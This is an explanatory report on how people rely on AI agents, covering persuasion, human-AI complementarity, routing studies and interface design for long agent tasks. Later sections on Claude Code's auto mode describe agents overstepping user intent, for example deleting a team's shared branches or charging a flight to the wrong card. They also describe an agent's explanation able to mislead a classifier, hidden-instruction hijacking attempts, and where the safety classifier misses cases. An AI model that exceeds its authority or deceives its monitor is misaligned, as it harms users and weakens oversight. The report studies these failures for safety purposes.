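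As agents improve, their users also see fewer mistakes to learn from. Suppose one agent fails on one task in 50 and another on one task in 200. After 20 tasks, the first has a 67% chance of a clean record and the second a 90% chance, so a clean record is weak evidence of which agent a person has. Mistakes the person doesn't notice make the record look even better. The quiz players could learn quickly because the agents were often wrong and the players soon found out.

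### Work that looks finished

Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task that contained an easily missed mistake. The participants, who were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They all used the same coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions said that the data did not show who had left, so each participant needed a proxy for leaving.

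Without guidance, the agent made up the stand-in from the same data it then used for its predictions. It might, for example, count everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then "predict" who will leave from their working hours. Such a model matches the stand-in almost perfectly but doesn't show who will really leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had models with this flaw. None of the 11 noticed it, although four were experts in data science.

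People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of the result. One designer sent only two prompts, one giving the agent the whole brief and one asking whether its work met all the requirements. He completed every part of the task but afterwards couldn't explain how the model worked. An expert who handed everything to a group of sub-agents ran out of time before he could review their work.

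Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but their evidence is weak. Work scored 52% for validity on average when participants left the implementation to the agent, and 62% when they steered it themselves. Only 17 participants produced enough to score, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The study also covers only one company, one task and one short session, and Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses to test.

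Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their work at the end (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), but their work was no better. They may have checked it less. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a survey in which office workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

### When the AI argues its case

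A user who doubts an agent's plan can ask it to justify the plan, but a convincing justification may not tell her much about whether the plan is good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. On British policy, the AI systems shifted people's views by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21p.

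The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

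Being persuaded is good evidence for a claim only if false claims are much less persuasive than true ones. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent's plan is sound, and the agent can convince her of 80% of sound plans. If it can convince her of only 20% of unsound ones, being convinced should raise her estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If it can convince her of 75% of unsound ones, her estimate should rise only to about 52%.

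The systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were instructed to persuade people, and most agents at work are not. But training on people's approval can also teach a model to make wrong answers convincing. Most of the persuasive effect in the experiments faded with time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. That fading does little to protect a user who has to approve a payment within the next minute.

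### What improves reliance

Confidence scores could help a lot if they were accurate. Teams in the tournament seldom chose between answers by confidence, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different developers had built the agents, so an answer one agent gave with 93% confidence could be less likely to be right than one another agent gave with 87%. Developers can correct this by adjusting each agent's stated confidence to match its record of right answers. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society that published his study, that displaying the probability of each suggestion might reduce automation bias, as might making people feel accountable for their decisions.

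People also judge an AI better when they know its track record on each kind of task. Quiz teams muted their AIs more often on music and spatial reasoning, where the AIs were weak, and let them answer on literature and military history. When two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Gor and colleagues suggest that interfaces should display this record as it builds up, so that users don't have to remember it. But someone has to check which answers were right, because a record that counted the 11 flawed models as successes would encourage people to repeat the mistake.

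Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar ways of making people think in 2021. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked them less. Huang and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because their five specialists decided first and then largely adopted the agent's view. Six other doctors, who saw the agent's output from the start, each correctly judged between three and 14 of the 35 cases it got wrong, but they also missed more of the cases it got right. Three of these six were less experienced residents, so the comparison can't show which order is better.

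Deciding first also takes time, so it best suits work where a mistake would be serious. Only two of the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study noticed or avoided the circular prediction. Both were data scientists who began by exploring the data and breaking the task into parts. One had finished only an eighth of the work when the 30 minutes ran out.

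## Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

A conscientious reviewer can make an AI's work worse. Suppose an AI decides 100 insurance claims and gets 90 right. A clerk reviews them, corrects five of the ten mistakes, and wrongly overturns seven of the good decisions. Together they get 88 right, two fewer than the AI alone. Whether a pair does better than either partner alone (complementarity) depends on how often each partner is right when the other is wrong, and on how well someone can tell which of them to believe.

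### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong the opportunity. The share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong is the risk. They put 3,957 questions to people and to AI models. Some questions asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others tested facts or reasoning. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI, the results were:

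| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI was therefore right on 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3% of the questions and the people on 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5%. A perfect chooser, who picks a right answer whenever either side has given one, would score the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. The perfect chooser's gain over the better partner always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

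Real choosers pick the wrong partner some of the time. This makes no difference when both are right or both are wrong. If a chooser picks the person in a fraction s of the opportunity cases and a fraction t of the risk cases, the pair's accuracy in percent is

65.3 + 12.7s − 15.5t.

The pair beats the AI only if s is more than about 1.22 times t (15.5/12.7). A chooser who tosses a coin has s = t = 0.5 and scores 63.9%, halfway between the person's score and the AI's. A chooser with fairly good judgement, who picks the person in 60% of the opportunity cases and 40% of the risk cases, scores 66.7%. That is 1.4 points better than the AI alone, out of a possible 12.7.

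The opportunity also shrinks when the partners tend to get the same questions wrong. The people were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, that figure would have been 62.5%, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 34.7% = 21.7%, and a perfect chooser would have scored 87.0%.

A less accurate partner can be more useful if its mistakes differ from the other partner's. On Shi and colleagues' held-out test questions, choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the people had it would have scored 79.1%. Doing the same with Sonnet and another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, would have scored 74.9%. The people were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. Two models built in similar ways from similar data may well make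 the same mistakes.

### What experiments with real pairs found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave them 370 separate comparisons. Some had measured accuracy and others had measured quite different things, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

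g = J × (M_pair − M_best) / s

M_pair is the pair's average score, M_best is the average score of whichever partner did better alone, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. J corrects for small samples and is usually just below 1. The average g was −0.23, so on average the pairs did significantly worse than the better partner alone. On a test where the better partner averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the pair would average about 67.7.

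The results differed greatly depending on which partner was better alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better and to lose when the AI was better. Following advice at random wouldn't explain this difference, because the pair's performance would then fall between the two partners' whichever was stronger. To gain, the person has to follow the advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In most of these experiments the person made the final choice, and people who understand a task better than the AI does are probably also better at judging its advice. If that is the reason, people will find it harder to add anything as AI systems overtake them.

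Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses on decision tasks and significantly better results on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of text. A pair writing an advertisement can use the AI's headline and the person's second paragraph, whereas a pair deciding whether a hotel review is fake has to settle on one answer. MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, lists creative tasks with generative AI among the most promising uses of a combination.

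The experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so few of them can have tested a language model that good, and none tested anything like the agents of 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an attempt to keep the evidence current by having AI agents find new studies, extract the results and add them to the analysis with very little human involvement. Its current estimate is g = −0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This range includes the earlier estimate of −0.23, so it doesn't show that pairs have got worse, but there is no sign that better AI has turned the average loss into a gain. The agents' extraction errors could also affect the estimate.

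One objection is that beating the better partner is the wrong standard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 preprint) acknowledges that comparing the pair with the person alone makes sense where the law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor has to sign every prescription, a hospital wants to know whether she does better with an AI than without one. But where the hospital could let either do the work alone, doing better than the doctor doesn't justify the expense of using both.

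### Feedback and explanations

People may do badly in these experiments because they rarely get the chance to learn how good the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies that contained Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments. In a typical study, participants came for a single session, had no practice, and judged about 30 cases without finding out whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 told participants the right answers.

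Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback, and with and without explanations of the AI's advice:

| | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses. Explanations with feedback were associated with gains, though the interval for those gains includes zero. Feedback seemed to make little difference when the AI gave no explanations.

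This pattern makes sense if people have to learn how to use an AI's explanations. Suppose an AI marks the area of each X-ray that led to its diagnosis. A radiologist who later learns the true diagnoses may discover that the AI is usually wrong when its mark is at the edge of the image. If she never learns them, she sees only that every diagnosis comes with a mark, which may reassure her even when the diagnosis is wrong.

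The evidence for this is thin. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 comparisons from at most ten studies, whereas the one for explanations alone is based on 148. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the better results with feedback may be due to something else, such as an easier task or a weaker AI. Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by accounting for each study feature that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and the direction of the results didn't change. They describe their findings as correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

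Most of the studies also reported only an average over the whole session, which wouldn't show whether participants improved along the way. Berger and colleagues could get case-by-case data for just three studies. In these, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had some useful sign of its accuracy.

Even if feedback works, many jobs provide little of it. Someone who uses an AI to shortlist job applicants, for example, will never find out how the rejected ones would have performed.

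### Letting a program choose

If people are poor at deciding when to believe the AI, a program might do it for them. In this approach, which researchers call routing, the person and the AI answer separately and the program selects which answer to use. The usual method compares how confident each side is, for example by using the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and the person's answer otherwise.

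In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The questions covered general knowledge, science, long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. About 420 non-specialists took part, and at least three answered each question. The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured the results on the other 952.

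GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, and the people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than GPT-5-mini alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain. The rules used the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of the questions, which left little room for a larger gain.

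The arithmetic shows why this was a hard case for routing. The opportunity was 8.9%, and since the AI was 19 points more accurate than the people, the risk must have been about 27.9%. The comparison with Shi and colleagues' results is instructive:

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Opportunity | 8.9% | 12.7% |
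| Risk | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Perfect chooser | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| s/t needed to beat the AI | 3.13 | 1.22 |

A perfect chooser would have scored almost the same in both studies. But to beat GPT-5-mini, a real chooser would have to pick the people's answer more than three times as often when only the people were right as when only GPT-5-mini was right. Choosing well enough was much easier in Shi and colleagues' study, because the people and models were almost equally accurate.

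Even so, routing hardly worked there either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment to that measure, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they used whichever routing rule did best on the test questions. This overstates how well routing would work in practice, because nobody would know in advance which rule that was. Routing still averaged 0.3 points below the better partner.

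Some individual results were better than this. Over all 3,163 test questions, choosing between Sonnet and the people according to which side's answers agreed more with each other raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%. The gain is probably real, but choosing perfectly would have added 12.1 points. On questions that required searching for facts, the best rule raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%. However, Gemini scored 89.2% on the same questions by itself, so anyone with access to both models would have done better to use Gemini alone.

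The questions in Shi and colleagues' study were also unusually favourable to people. The researchers excluded tasks on which a model already scored 70% or more, because there would have been little to gain. In one excluded test, the model had to find hidden flaws in software and got 95.8% right. The 12.7% opportunity therefore applies to tasks that are hard for AI models, not to the average task that people might hand to an agent.

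### Why confidence is a poor guide

A routing rule has to identify the cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. The AI's confidence only loosely indicates which cases these are, and it can fail to do so in several ways.

The AI may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best of the 39 measures that Xu and colleagues tried scored about 0.81. On 306 questions about deceptive AI assistants, every measure scored about 0.5. Shi and colleagues found values of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's.

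Better calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence, and a routing rule can't use that confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues found that adjusting the models' confidence to match their record made the confidence more accurate on average but didn't reliably help identify errors.

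Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer has a similar weakness, since a model can make the same mistake every time. In Shi and colleagues' questions about household robots, for example, Sonnet accepted 39 unsafe tasks in all five of its answers, while the people unanimously and rightly refused them. The routing rule used the AI's answer when both sides were unanimous, so it approved all 39 tasks.

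Even when low confidence correctly signals that the AI is probably wrong, the person may be no better. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. It got 37.7% of them right, and the people got 35.2%. Questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The best routing rule raised the score on these questions to 41.8%, a gain of only five questions, which was significant only when the researchers analysed each person's answers separately.

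Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in questions on which Sonnet's five answers disagreed. On questions about local customs, only the people were right 33 times and only Sonnet was right 17 times. On reasoning puzzles, the counts were 11 and 17. Giving people every question on which Sonnet's answers disagreed would therefore improve results on customs and worsen them on puzzles.

A router could instead assign questions by subject. Xu and colleagues found that people and GPT-5-mini detected different kinds of deception in conversations where an AI tutor was secretly pursuing its own goal. People noticed when the tutor kept steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini detected suspicious links presented as learning materials. The two overlapped so little that this looks like an ideal basis for dividing the work.

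Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into written instructions and had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and decide who should answer it. Across the eight sets, this approach scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance. It scored about five points higher than the AI at spotting lies but about seven points lower on questions about customs. Patterns that Xu and colleagues had found in one collection of questions mostly did not hold in another. Such patterns might be more useful to people who work with the same agent on the same kind of task every day, because the patterns would be less likely to change.

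### Help that removes the differences

Routing uses the person's answer as it is, but the AI could instead help her before she answers. If the help made her better at spotting the AI's mistakes, the pair would have more opportunity to beat the better of the two. But people tend to follow an AI's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and a person who agrees with the AI more often will correct it less.

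In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, seeing these raised individuals' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The pair matched the AI mainly because people adopted its right answers. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

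Shi and colleagues tested a similar method with Sonnet on all 3,957 questions. To discourage people from just taking the first suggestion, they showed up to three answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in each. In a second method, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others to the person.

| | Unassisted | With Sonnet's suggestions | Unassisted | With Gemini's sub-questions |
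|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions that model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People who had Gemini's help were more accurate overall than people who worked alone, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or Gemini has it, would have scored 76.6% with unassisted people. With assisted people it would have scored only about 71%, because they were right and Gemini wrong in only about 8% of cases. With Sonnet's suggestions, the perfect chooser's score falls from 78.0% to about 72%.

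In one example from the study, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fitted his or her demographic group. It answered "statistically less likely", which implied that the user was male, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three people working alone recognised this reply as deceptive. Of three others who saw Sonnet's suggestions, two chose "truthful". The suggestions included a plausible argument that the reply was truthful and another that it wasn't. In two of the eight question sets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

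Gemini's sub-questions were meant to keep people thinking, but they often left people little to do. On the questions about customs, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers itself. When people had to compare two replies to a user, Gemini sometimes split the comparison into steps that all led to its own choice, so people worked through the steps and reached the same choice.

Dividing a question into parts can also leave out what people need to judge. In one conversation used to test Xu and colleagues' version of this method, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which was what the people were supposed to judge. The method produced wrong answers to all 17 low-confidence deception questions in the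 test. It did better with questions made up of separate parts, such as finding a politician from several dates, where it raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on a sample of 20, compared with 30% for the AI alone.

Shi and colleagues recruited their assisted and unassisted groups separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference between the groups may come from who took part. For some questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they were helping people, so the help was worse than it could have been. Xu and colleagues' results are also milder, since their participants corrected no fewer errors with help than without it. It is safer to conclude that neither kind of help reliably makes people better at catching the AI's errors, and that it may make them worse.

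Other results were favourable. On Shi and colleagues' test questions, people given Gemini's sub-questions scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone and 64.6% for people alone. This meets the usual definition of complementarity, although Sonnet alone scored 67.0%. Rishub Jain, who led both research projects, and colleagues had earlier found a gain in fact-checking. Xu and colleagues report that the AI in that study was right 87.7% of the time, people 80.6%, and a combination of the two 89.3%. The help that worked there gave people the search results and evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, so they made their own judgements and their mistakes stayed different from the AI's.

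### When a combination can help

A pair does not always have to choose between two answers. If the answer is a number, the partners can average their estimates, and then each can correct part of the other's error without anyone knowing who is right. Suppose an AI and a builder both estimate how many days a job will take. Neither is consistently too high or too low, but the AI is typically off by a = 10 days and the builder by h = 15. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight to give the builder's estimate is

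w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h).

With r = 0.3, this comes to about 0.23, and the weighted average is typically off by 9.3 days, which is better than the AI alone. An equal average would be off by 10.2 days, slightly worse than the AI. If r is 10/15 or more, the builder's estimate should get no positive weight. So a less accurate partner can help if her errors are different enough and the pair gives her estimate the right weight. In a 2022 study of image classification, Mark Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that a person and a machine can differ in accuracy and still do better together, but how much they can differ depends on how closely their judgements are correlated.

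According to Berger and colleagues, such statistical combinations of independent judgements have a good record. The losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' review come from experiments in which people saw the AI's output and had to decide how to use it. This suggests that the losses are due less to what people know than to how they combine it with the AI's output. For decisions that matter enough, an organisation could collect the person's estimate before they see the AI's, then combine the two with a formula. But the formula needs numerical estimates and a record of past errors, and most of what agents produce is not numerical.

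Checking can also make choosing easy. If an AI marks a possible typing error in a manuscript, the proofreader can usually see at once whether it is one. She can then accept all the AI's correct findings, reject its false alarms and add the errors she found herself, so the pair will catch whatever either would have caught alone. In terms of the arithmetic, s is close to 1 and t close to 0. The same holds for a program that passes a thorough test or a proof that a computer has verified. The medical questions in Bean and colleagues' trial were at the other extreme. The models had often named a relevant condition, but the participants had no good way to recognise it.

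People also know things that aren't available to the AI. In most of the experiments above, both partners saw the same question, and the AI had more relevant knowledge. But a traveller choosing among five flights that an agent has found knows how much she hates changing planes. The agent lacks that evidence, so she can improve the choice even if her judgement is no better than the agent's in general. An editor choosing among 20 AI-written headlines has a similar advantage if she knows her readers. This may be another reason why pairs in Vaccaro and colleagues' review did better at creative work, and it is a reason to expect complementarity to last longer in deciding what to do than in working out facts.

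Trials of realistic work often compare people with and without the AI but don't test the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity. The Spanish family doctors who did better with a diagnostic assistant are an example of augmentation. The study of hormone disorders allows a rough comparison with the AI alone. The agent's first choice was right in 47 of the 82 cases. The five junior specialists who used it learned a lot from it, but none of them can have got more than 46 right.

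Counting right answers can also understate what a person contributes, because some mistakes matter more than others. On one group of household tasks in Shi and colleagues' study, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused one that people accepted. If every mistake counts equally, using people's answers instead of Sonnet's avoids 49 mistakes and adds 17, a net gain of 32. If accepting an unsafe task does ten times as much harm as refusing a safe one, the net gain equals avoiding 446 needless refusals. A person who made the pair slightly less accurate overall could still be worth including if she prevented the most harmful errors.

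More capable AI will make the chooser's job harder. Suppose Sonnet's successor is right on 95% of questions like those in Shi and colleagues' study, while people still score 62.5% and correct 36.7% of its errors. Only the person would be right on 1.8% of questions (the opportunity), and only the AI on 34.3% (the risk). To match the AI's accuracy, a chooser would have to pick the person almost 19 times as often when she alone was right as when she alone was wrong. No method that either team tested comes near that. A person could still help if someone knew which few cases to show her, for example because an error would be serious or because the answer depended on what she wanted.

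## Interfaces for handing long tasks to agents

An agent that works for several days does far more than a person can review, so its interface has to show them the few things they need to see. Suppose a city's library service is losing borrowers and wants to know why. On Monday an analyst gives an agent five years of loan records, and on Friday she has to present the findings to the council. She has to tell the agent what she wants, agree on a plan, decide what it may do without asking, monitor its work, check its report, and reverse any mistakes, and the interface can fail at any of these stages.

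### Stating the goal and the limits

The analyst will probably say what she wants to find out but may forget to say what the agent has to leave alone. The records contain borrowers' names and addresses, and the checkout desks in every branch use the same database. Before the agent starts, the interface should show her how the agent has interpreted the goal and the limits. It might show that the agent will count people as lost if they have borrowed nothing for 12 months, work on a copy of the database, and keep personal data on the library's computers. Otherwise, she may discover on Thursday that the agent counted everyone who had switched to e-books as lost.

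She also needs a realistic idea of what the agent can do. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) condenses 106 papers into 14 principles, the first of which is to tell users about an agent's abilities and limitations before they use it. Three evaluators rated nine deployed agents, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and the companion app Character.ai, from −2 (principle violated) to +2 (principle followed). The agents did best on principles about conduct during a conversation, but averaged −0.67 on making their role clear at the outset and giving users time to learn how to work with them.

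Many of the studies behind these principles used scripted agents that could do very little. Zhu and colleagues reply that the principles depend on the relationship between a person and an agent, not on the technology. This is plausible for general advice, such as setting accurate expectations. But researchers would have to retest more specific findings, such as how users react to a particular kind of error.

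### Agreeing on a plan

A plan lets the analyst correct the agent before it has done any work. The interface should show her the steps, who will do each one, and which choices could change the conclusion. If she sees only a progress bar, a bad assumption the agent makes on Monday can affect all its work until Friday.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an editable plan in a document that a researcher and an agent share. The agent proposes steps, and the researcher can rewrite them, add others, and assign each one to herself or the agent. They can run the steps one at a time, so she can correct each output before the next step uses it. Because the agent works in her project document, she doesn't have to explain background she has already written there. Doctoral students the team interviewed beforehand had asked for this.

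Many other systems treat planning and execution as separate stages, which causes trouble when early results change what should come next. If the library agent's second step shows that three branches closed for repairs last year, the analyst will want to add a step that sets them aside. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Feng and colleagues found that *Cocoa* gave people more control over the agent than a chat interface did, and was about as easy to use. Seven researchers who used it in their own work for a week valued being able to assign steps explicitly. Both studies were small, and more control doesn't guarantee better research.

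Magentic-UI, a 2025 system from Microsoft Research for agents that use the web, lets people edit the plan before the agent starts. They can take over the browser while the agent works, and the agent asks for approval before actions that are hard to reverse. On a test of general assistant tasks, the agent completed about 30% of the tasks alone and about 52% when it could consult a simulated user who had extra information. Real users may not have that information ready, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

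People seem to read plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Part of the difference must be that a plan contains more to disagree with, but a plan also describes the work in terms its user understands. In Ma and colleagues' study, 11 professionals overlooked a circular prediction in their finished models. They might have noticed it in a plan that said "define likely leavers by their working hours, then predict them from their working hours".

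### When the agent calls on the person

The agent could also take charge of the plan and consult the person only when it needs her. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Human Tool*. Language-model agents already choose among software tools by reading a description of what each one does. Tang and colleagues gave the agent a similar description of its user, covering her skills, her knowledge and the decisions that need her approval. The library agent might analyse the loans by itself but ask the analyst which branches the council is thinking of closing.

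Thirty-two people took part, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories. Each worked once with the new system and once with an ordinary chat interface that used the same model, GPT-4o. Travel plans made with the new system met 86.7% of the requirements, compared with 72.7% for those made with the chat interface. Independent raters also preferred the stories written with the new system. Story writers reported about 20% less mental effort when using it, while the reduction for travel planners could have been due to chance.

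These are large gains, but each session lasted only 15 minutes, and participants often credited the system's step-by-step guidance. Such guidance might also help in an interface where the person stays in charge. Some participants felt "carried along", which would matter more over a week.

The experiment didn't test another risk, which is that a person who only answers the agent's questions will miss any decision the agent doesn't recognise as hers to make. The agent that charged a flight to the wrong card didn't treat the payment as its user's decision, so under this arrangement it would not have asked her about it.

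### Why people approve everything

A plan can't list every command that the agent will run, so the analyst also has to decide what the agent may do without asking. Claude Code used to ask for permission, by default, before running a command or changing a file. This may be less safe than it seems, because Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in an earlier count.

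Approving 97% of requests would be reasonable if 97% of them were harmless, and most probably are. But people stop reading requests because most are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. The analyst would have to read for almost three hours, on average, to catch one dangerous command. Her care would make no difference for the other 999 requests, so she would come to believe that she can safely approve requests without reading them.

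Anthropic tested how well people notice a dangerous permission request among ordinary ones. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5%.

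The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the requests with its own product. Even so, a real user would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

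About five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early on, so tiredness explains only part of the failure, and asking less often would not be enough. The wording probably matters too. The analyst learns little from a long database command, but she would know what she was agreeing to if the request read "this will permanently delete 12,000 loan records from the live system."

Many users were already avoiding permission requests. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An interface with too many permission requests can therefore leave users less protected than one with fewer.

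### What replaces the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and small-team users of Claude Code, and it has since announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow each risky action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can restore the old versions. The classifier checks most other actions, such as terminal commands and requests to outside websites.

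The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. For example, an agent might justify deleting a database by writing that the user had implicitly agreed to it. The classifier also doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed.

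The classifier works in two steps to limit false alarms. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, this step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second step reasons at length about only the actions the first has flagged, then decides whether to block them. Adding it reduced that figure to 0.4%, but let more dangerous actions through.

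In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the tester had approved, and missed only six that the tester had refused. But those commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done, or tried to do, more than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be from 9% to 30%.

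In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Consent can be hard to judge from a request such as "Clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and the request could mean the copies on the user's own computer or those the whole team shares. The user would know which she meant, but a classifier has to infer it. One of Anthropic's agents, given this request, deleted the shared branches.

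Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the newest Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This was mostly due to the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without any permission checks.

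Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The analyst might sensibly let the agent work freely on the copied records, have the classifier check everything else, and keep a few decisions for herself, such as sending the report to the council. She would then see few enough requests to consider each one, which would also be consistent with the rule about when an agent should ask.

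### Watching and interrupting

By Wednesday the library agent may have run several thousand commands. The analyst doesn't want to read them, but she needs to be able to tell whether the work is still on course. The interface should show her which step of the plan the agent has reached, what it has found since she last looked, and where it has departed from the plan. It should also let her stop the agent without losing its work. If she has only a raw log, she will probably either spend her day reading it or ignore it until Friday.

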